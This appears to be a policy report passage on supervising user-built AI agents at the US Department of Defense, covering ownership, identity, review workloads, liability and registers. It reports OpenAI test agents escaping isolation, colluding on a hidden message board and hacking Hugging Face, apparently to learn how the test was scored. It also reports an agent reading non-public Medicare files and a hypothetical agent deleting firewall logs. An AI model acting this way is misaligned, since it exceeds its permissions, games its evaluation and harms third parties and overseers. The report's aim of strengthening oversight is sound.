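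When an agency revokes Keller's clearance after a failed recheck, it also reviews what she had access to. Graves argues that an intelligence agency would have to go further with an AI agent that failed a recheck after summarising reports for six months, because the agent might have left out or played down evidence without anyone noticing. The supplier could repair the model, but the agency would have to find every assessment the agent had influenced and decide which to reopen.

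## Who supervises AI agents at work, and who answers for the harm they do?

Any soldier or civil servant in the US Department of Defense can now build an AI agent without writing code. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced in March that Google had added Agent Designer, a tool that builds an agent from a user's description of a task in ordinary language. The user can then share the agent with a team "for immediate deployment", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

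### GenAI.mil and its user-built agents

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. Popular ones draft reports on lessons learned from an operation, or estimates of what a new operation would need. Others describe images or analyse financial data. A person is supposed to check each draft before submitting it.

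By mid-April staff had used these agents in 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 per agent. A session is one person using one agent once. A popular agent could account for thousands of sessions a week, so people must have tried many of the others once or twice and then abandoned them. An abandoned agent can still be a security problem if it keeps its access to files after the person who built it changes jobs.

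The current number of agents is unclear. In June the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) said staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands". Two weeks later, Edwards (2026) put the number at more than 100,000 in *Cameron Stanley*. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims more than half a million. The figures may cover different things, but the department had similar trouble counting its armed guards.

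DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI "every day". Eleven days later the CDAO said 1.6 million had used GenAI.mil at some point, so daily use was probably much lower. Fortune (2026) noted that nobody had yet shown whether the work was any good.

A captain who leads a military AI task force said an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He was describing his own team's work and did not say how often the agent made mistakes.

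When asked about safety, officials point to the department's testing team and the platform's security authorisation. GenAI.mil is approved for Impact Level 5, which covers the most sensitive unclassified data. That approval is evidence that the platform protects data, but not that a particular sergeant's agent does its job correctly. Testers would have had to examine almost 3,000 agents a day to keep up with the number created in the first five weeks.

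The platform has since become more complicated to supervise. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT, which users can also customise, and Grok. Suppliers are also selling the department ready-made agents. Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* advertises agents for logistics and recruiting.

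Army Cyber Command is introducing agents much more cautiously. It began in April with a few jobs, such as data engineer, and trained the agents in an isolated test network before letting them onto the Army's own. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says people check the agents' work every day and decide which tasks an agent may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). In October he said that none had "strayed to this point" (The Vanguard USA, *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*). This is encouraging, but the agents had worked for only six months, under tight limits that Eubank plans to loosen.

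The cautious approach needs skilled people, and the department has fewer than it used to. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that one official said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme, and presented GenAI.mil as part of the answer. If agents replace the people who understood the work, there may be nobody left who can tell when an agent gets it wrong.

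### How an office can supervise an agent

On 1 May 2026 six cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, including CISA, the American civilian agency, published joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. Its owner has let it change almost any file on the organisation's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that could have revealed an attack.

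A named official should own the agent. The agencies tell organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The owner decides what the agent is for and needs the authority to stop it. If an agent on GenAI.mil has thousands of users in other units, its owner should be an office that will still exist after the builder leaves. The builder is the obvious owner, but soldiers change posts every few years.

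Each agent also needs its own identity, established by a secret digital key that no other agent or person uses. If the update agent borrowed Ruth Keller's account, the records would show that she had deleted the logs. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and blocking all others from the network. Someone should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

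American intelligence agencies do not yet have a shared system for this. Their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, has suggested giving each AI agent the equivalent of a digital birth certificate and planned to start testing identity tools in autumn 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026).

Identity is useful mainly because it lets the office limit access. The update agent has to change program files but has no reason to touch the logs, so its key should not give it access to them. This follows the "zero trust" approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which a network checks each request instead of trusting everyone already inside it. The cyber agencies recommend this approach for agents too. They warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts up, because an attacker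 could exploit a permission that should have lapsed.

Minimum access is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. Cossa points out that zero trust starts from giving as little access as possible, whereas an agent is useful because it can find its own way to finish a task. If an office underestimates the access an agent needs, the agent will keep stopping and staff will press for more. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, adds that combining permitted data can produce secret information. An agent allowed to read maintenance, supply and deployment records could work out which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days.

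Some actions should wait for a person's approval. The agencies suggest that other agents could check actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve those with high stakes. Deleting logs is a high-stakes action because they may be impossible to restore. The official who approves an action must have the time and knowledge to refuse it. The same concern is one reason for the US rules on inherently governmental functions.

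Logs let investigators find out what an agent did. They should record each instruction, each tool the agent used and each change in its permissions, and the agent should be unable to edit them. But the agencies warn that logs can be enormous and repetitive. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the account and a third sends the money, the logs may not show which agent caused an error. The people reading the logs also need to understand them, and many of Microsoft's "digital escorts" would have struggled to do so.

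Finally, the office must be able to withdraw access quickly. The agencies recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return the system to an earlier state. They also recommend that any authority one agent passes to another should expire on a set date. Opexus forgot to close one account when it dismissed the Akhter brothers, whereas an office that shuts down an AI agent might have to find dozens of smaller agents created by that agent.

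The agencies support this advice mainly with invented scenarios, so it is hard to know how much each measure would reduce harm. Their strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. None of the advice is binding, and the Department of Defense has not followed this part, although the National Security Agency, one of the six agencies, is part of the department. The department lets its staff use agents on its most sensitive unclassified data, and Eubank wants agents that can help to attack enemy networks.

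Officials have serious reasons to want AI tools approved quickly. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the CDAO, calls the adoption of AI a race that the United States could lose by taking five to ten years over each new tool. Slow approval can also drive staff to commercial chatbots that nobody supervises. Michael said that before GenAI.mil people did not know which tools they could use or for what, "so we just blew through that." Giving staff a safe platform may well be better than imposing a ban they ignore. These are reasons to make approved agents easy to get, but they do not justify leaving an agent with thousands of users without an owner or expiry date.

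### Supervision that stops after approval

Public bodies are used to approving a computer system once and then leaving it alone. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate data protection and cyber security units in those agencies could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when a project began, entered a new stage or used new data, but the units did not usually monitor the system afterwards.

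This suits software that does the same thing every day. An agent may take thousands of different actions after approval, and a distant data protection officer can't rule on each one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the office using an agent has to do most of the daily supervision, while a central unit handles tests and occasional audits. But their interviewees said that colleagues in ordinary offices had little technical skill and were already overworked. Some project teams described their dealings with the checking units as adversarial, and a few had scaled back their plans before asking for approval.

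Six interviews are a small sample, and all the officials had joined an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. Although none of the findings come from a defence ministry, GenAI.mil may share the weakness they describe, because its security authorisation covers the platform while users keep creating agents.

### How many actions can people review?

Suppose a command has 1,000 agents and each takes 500 actions a day. Nobody can read 500,000 actions, so a filter picks out the suspicious ones. If it flags 0.1% of them and a person needs six minutes to review each, the command has 500 reviews to do, which take 50 hours of staff time every day. Small changes in the flag rate make a large difference:

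| Share of actions flagged | Reviews a day | Staff-hours a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50 | 7 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 500 | 63 |

The filter that flags the fewest actions is also the most likely to miss a harmful one. Suppose that five of the 500,000 actions are harmful, and that a filter that flags 0.1% of actions catches four of them. The other 496 flagged actions are harmless. A reviewer who handles 80 cases a day will see a harmful action about once every day and a half, and will approve nearly everything else. A filter that flags more actions might also catch the fifth harmful one, but the command would have to hire dozens more people to review harmless ones. Counterintelligence officers face the same trade-off when they use the polygraph.

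After weeks of harmless cases, reviewers are likely to start approving by habit. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case instead of six minutes can finish all 500 in just over four hours. The command's figures would then show no backlog and a large saving in staff, much as USIS reported its best delivery times while it was skipping reviews. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, write that people tend to trust an AI's recommendations even when they know these may be wrong.

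Managers can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding fake harmful actions to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing images of weapons on X-ray screens. Managers can also require a written reason for approving the riskiest actions and limit how long anyone reviews without a break.

Reading a random sample of the actions the filter passed would help much less. If one harmful action slips through each day, a person who reads 200 of that day's passed actions has about a 0.04% chance of finding it. Testing the filter itself with known bad actions would be better.

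The staff cost could be manageable. GenAI.mil's users were running about 180,000 sessions a week in April. If each session contained 20 actions and a filter flagged 0.1% of them, about nine full-time reviewers could spend six minutes on each flagged action. The department could easily afford nine reviewers, but it would find it harder to recruit people who understand thousands of jobs and to build a filter that recognises harmful actions across them.

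Human review is also too slow for some work. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, wants networks that detect an intrusion within minutes and defend themselves without waiting for people to read logs. Through Project Griffin, the Army is looking for agents that can respond to attacks on its networks. An Army official said its current monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, but did not say how often it raises a false alarm. The false-alarm rate will matter much more once an agent can shut down a server without human approval.

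### Two incidents in 2026

The next two cases involved OpenAI's agents, neither of which was working for a state. An agency that used such agents would face the same problem of noticing what they had done.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its August report on the incident.

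METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. A supervisor who checked each agent separately might have missed the danger, because much of the evidence was in the messages between them.

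In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A single agent reading files is much harder to notice than hundreds of agents breaking in, because it may do no damage and its visit may look like ordinary traffic. The website's owner may then depend on the agent's developer to find the intrusion in the developer's own logs and report it.

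A state that hires an AI supplier can make this duty explicit. American defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that rule mainly covers attacks on the contractor's own systems and the defence information they hold. It was not written for cases where a contractor's software breaks into someone else's systems. A contract could require the supplier to tell the department and the victim within a fixed time, starting when anyone at the supplier sees good evidence of an intrusion. The supplier would also have to monitor its agents' outside connections, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a reason not to look for intrusions.

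### Who can a victim sue?

A court cannot jail an AI agent or collect a fine from something that owns no money, so people or organisations have to answer for the harm it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. With a military agent, however, several people or organisations may have shaped what it did.

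Suppose an Army AI agent traces a cyberattack to a server in Ohio and shuts the server down. The server belongs to a hospital whose computers the attackers had hijacked, and a patient is badly hurt because of the shutdown. One company trained the model. A second, the integrator, connected it to the Army's tools. The Army decided the agent could act without approval, and a captain was on duty to supervise it.

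The hospital would probably sue the Army first, but it can sue the United States only where the government has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over negligence by federal employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so the hospital would have to show that a person had been careless, perhaps by giving the agent too much access. The government could answer that the person's decision was a policy choice, and the act bars suits over policy choices. The act also excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime, so a hospital in Baghdad would have even less chance in an American court.

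The state can still be responsible under international law, because a government answers to other governments for what its armed forces do, even when they use software to do it. But the patient would have to rely on their own government to bring a claim.

The captain has strong protection from a personal suit, because federal law generally makes the United States the defendant in place of an employee who was negligent at work. The Army could still discipline the captain or prosecute for dereliction of duty. This would be fair if the captain had ignored a clear warning, but not if the captain had been given 500 alerts and 30 seconds for each. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, as in the second case, absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An official who signs for an agent should therefore be able to refuse it, limit it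 or ask for more reviewers.

### Could contractor immunity protect an AI supplier?

The two companies would argue that they had only supplied what the Army ordered. They could rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit over a Marine who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from suits over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned the government about dangers that only the maker knew of.

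An AI model doesn't fit these conditions well. The Army can specify how fast an agent must respond or which networks it may touch, but nobody can specify in advance how a large model will react to every situation. If the contract required the integrator to block any action outside the Army's own network, and the block failed, the integrator did not meet the specification. If the Army had ordered the integrator to remove the block, the integrator would have a much better defence. The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely*, about the Bagram bombing, supports this distinction.

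The developer's position depends more on what it knew and disclosed. Suppose its own tests showed that the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assigned targets. If the developer gave those results to the Army, it could say that officials had accepted the risk, but if it hid them, it would lose the protection of *Boyle*. This gives suppliers a reason to disclose weaknesses, which partly offsets the fear that Anthropic's experience may have created.

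The department's insistence on "any lawful use" could also help suppliers in court, because the less control a company has over how the department uses its model, the more easily it can argue that the department made the decision. It could not argue this about a fault it introduced in training.

After *GEO*, a supplier may have to go to trial to show that it followed lawful orders, and CACI's long fight for immunity shows how slow such cases can be. The hospital would still need evidence. The agent's logs would be the most useful records, but the government could withhold them by claiming that they contain state secrets. A supplier might also persuade the department to agree in the contract to cover its losses, and then taxpayers would pay even if the supplier had been careless.

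Courts have hardly begun to decide such cases, so liability is uncertain. The parties could reduce this uncertainty by setting out in the contract who is responsible for what. A sensible division would make the developer answer for faults in the model and for hiding test results, the integrator for the tools and limits it built, and the agency for the tasks and permissions it chose. The agency should also compensate victims first and then recover the money from its suppliers, because a victim such as a hospital should not have to work out which of three organisations caused a failure it could not see.

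### Should an agent refuse unlawful orders?

Compensation comes too late if a government uses agents to break the law on purpose. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge orders it. They call an agent that obeys its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, the law could place duties on agents without treating them as people or giving them rights. They think the case for designing agents this way is strongest for those that do powerful government jobs.

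They point out that a leader who wants to spy on political opponents now needs analysts, technicians and lawyers to help, and some of them may refuse or disclose the plan. Soldiers also have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly criminal. If obedient AI agents did all of this work, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Goodwin and Salem make the same point about career civil servants, one of whom disclosed the Trump administration's attempt in 2019 to withhold military aid from Ukraine.

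Many officers would object that an agent, like a rifle, is a tool that should not judge whether its orders are legal, because a commander has to know that equipment will work. The law is also often unclear. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on how many civilians are in a building and how valuable the target is. Lawyers who have all the facts still disagree, and an agent may have only some of them. An enemy who learned what made the agent refuse could fake the evidence, for example by making a military convoy look like an ambulance column. Somebody also has to teach the agent what the law means, and if the developer does it, a private company's reading of the law could decide what an elected government can do.

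The objection is persuasive for hard cases and for weapons that must react in seconds, but much weaker for orders that no lawyer would defend. An agent does not need a subtle theory of law to refuse an order to forge evidence against a journalist or to delete records that a court has ordered an agency to keep. The comparison with a rifle also fails for an agent that plans and carries out a whole task, because the agent replaces the soldier or clerk as well as the equipment.

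An agent that refuses an order should do so openly and refer the order to a person, as the cyber agencies recommend for uncertain cases. It should not quietly do the work badly or contact a newspaper. The referral should go to a military lawyer or an inspector general, because it would achieve little if it went straight back to the officer who gave the order. The reviewer should have the power to overrule the agent and a duty to record why. The government, not the developer, should publish the list of laws that an agent must follow. It should also test the agent on lawful and unlawful orders, counting both the lawful orders it refuses and the unlawful ones it obeys.

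One practical obstacle is that developers cannot yet make agents follow rules reliably. GPT-6 Astra broke plain instructions in some of AISI's tests, and a statute is harder to obey than a list of permitted computers. The other obstacle is American law. Hegseth's policy covers only lawful uses, so in principle it allows for an agent that refuses to commit crimes. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer might fear the same treatment if its agent and the department disagreed about what was lawful. The department could solve this by asking for such refusals in the contract.

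Goodwin and Salem would rather have Congress ban contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the department to certify that it does not use AI in these ways. A ban is easier to enforce than good judgement inside a model, but it would cover only the abuses that Congress had thought of. Certification would depend on the honesty of the official who signs it.

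### Public registers of agents

Outsiders could use a register to find out which agents a government uses and whom to contact about them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that agents carry identifiers, so that anyone who deals with an agent can find out what it is and who is responsible for it. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had carried identifiers, the company might have known at once to call OpenAI. But an attacker would remove the identifier, and an agent already outside its limits might use a stolen account, so identifiers will work best for honest mistakes.

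American civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI, but White House rules exempt the Department of Defense. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy that knew which model defends a naval network could practise against the same one. That reason does not apply to an agent that drafts travel forms or helps recruiters. The department could publish entries for ordinary office work and total numbers for everything else, and give the full register to congressional committees and inspectors.

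A register of hundreds of thousands of agents would be of little use if most had been abandoned. Each entry should expire unless its owner renews it, and the agent's access should end the same day. The register would depend less on self-reporting than the department's contractor database does, because software can fill in much of an entry when a user creates an agent. Someone would still need to check the description, since an agent labelled "admin helper" might be able to send payments.

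### Audit units inside agencies

Someone inside the agency has to check that owners, registers and reviewers comply with the rules. An audit unit could pick agents at random, ask their owners what each one is for, and try to make the agents misbehave. It could also order an office, without warning, to shut down an agent, and time the shutdown. Unlike an outside auditor, it could see classified work every day. Goodwin and Salem go further and want the government to employ people who can build its AI tools, so that it depends less on private companies.

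The Department of Defense has a small office for some of this work, the Responsible AI Division, but its record is poor. In February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten posts, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which summarises press accounts of an October report by GAO. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. A council for sharing advice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The department agreed that it should address the staff shortage, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

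More staff would not solve the whole problem, because the division also has a conflict of interest. It belongs to the CDAO, which is also responsible for getting AI tools to as many people as possible. Robert Malpass, a senior official there, praised the office's testers at a conference in spring 2026 and then said, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" Auditors who find a dangerous agent may have to slow down a project their own superiors are promoting. The department's inspector general does not have this conflict and already investigates contractors. To supervise agents, the inspector general's office would need engineers who can test them and the power to suspend an agent while its owner appeals.
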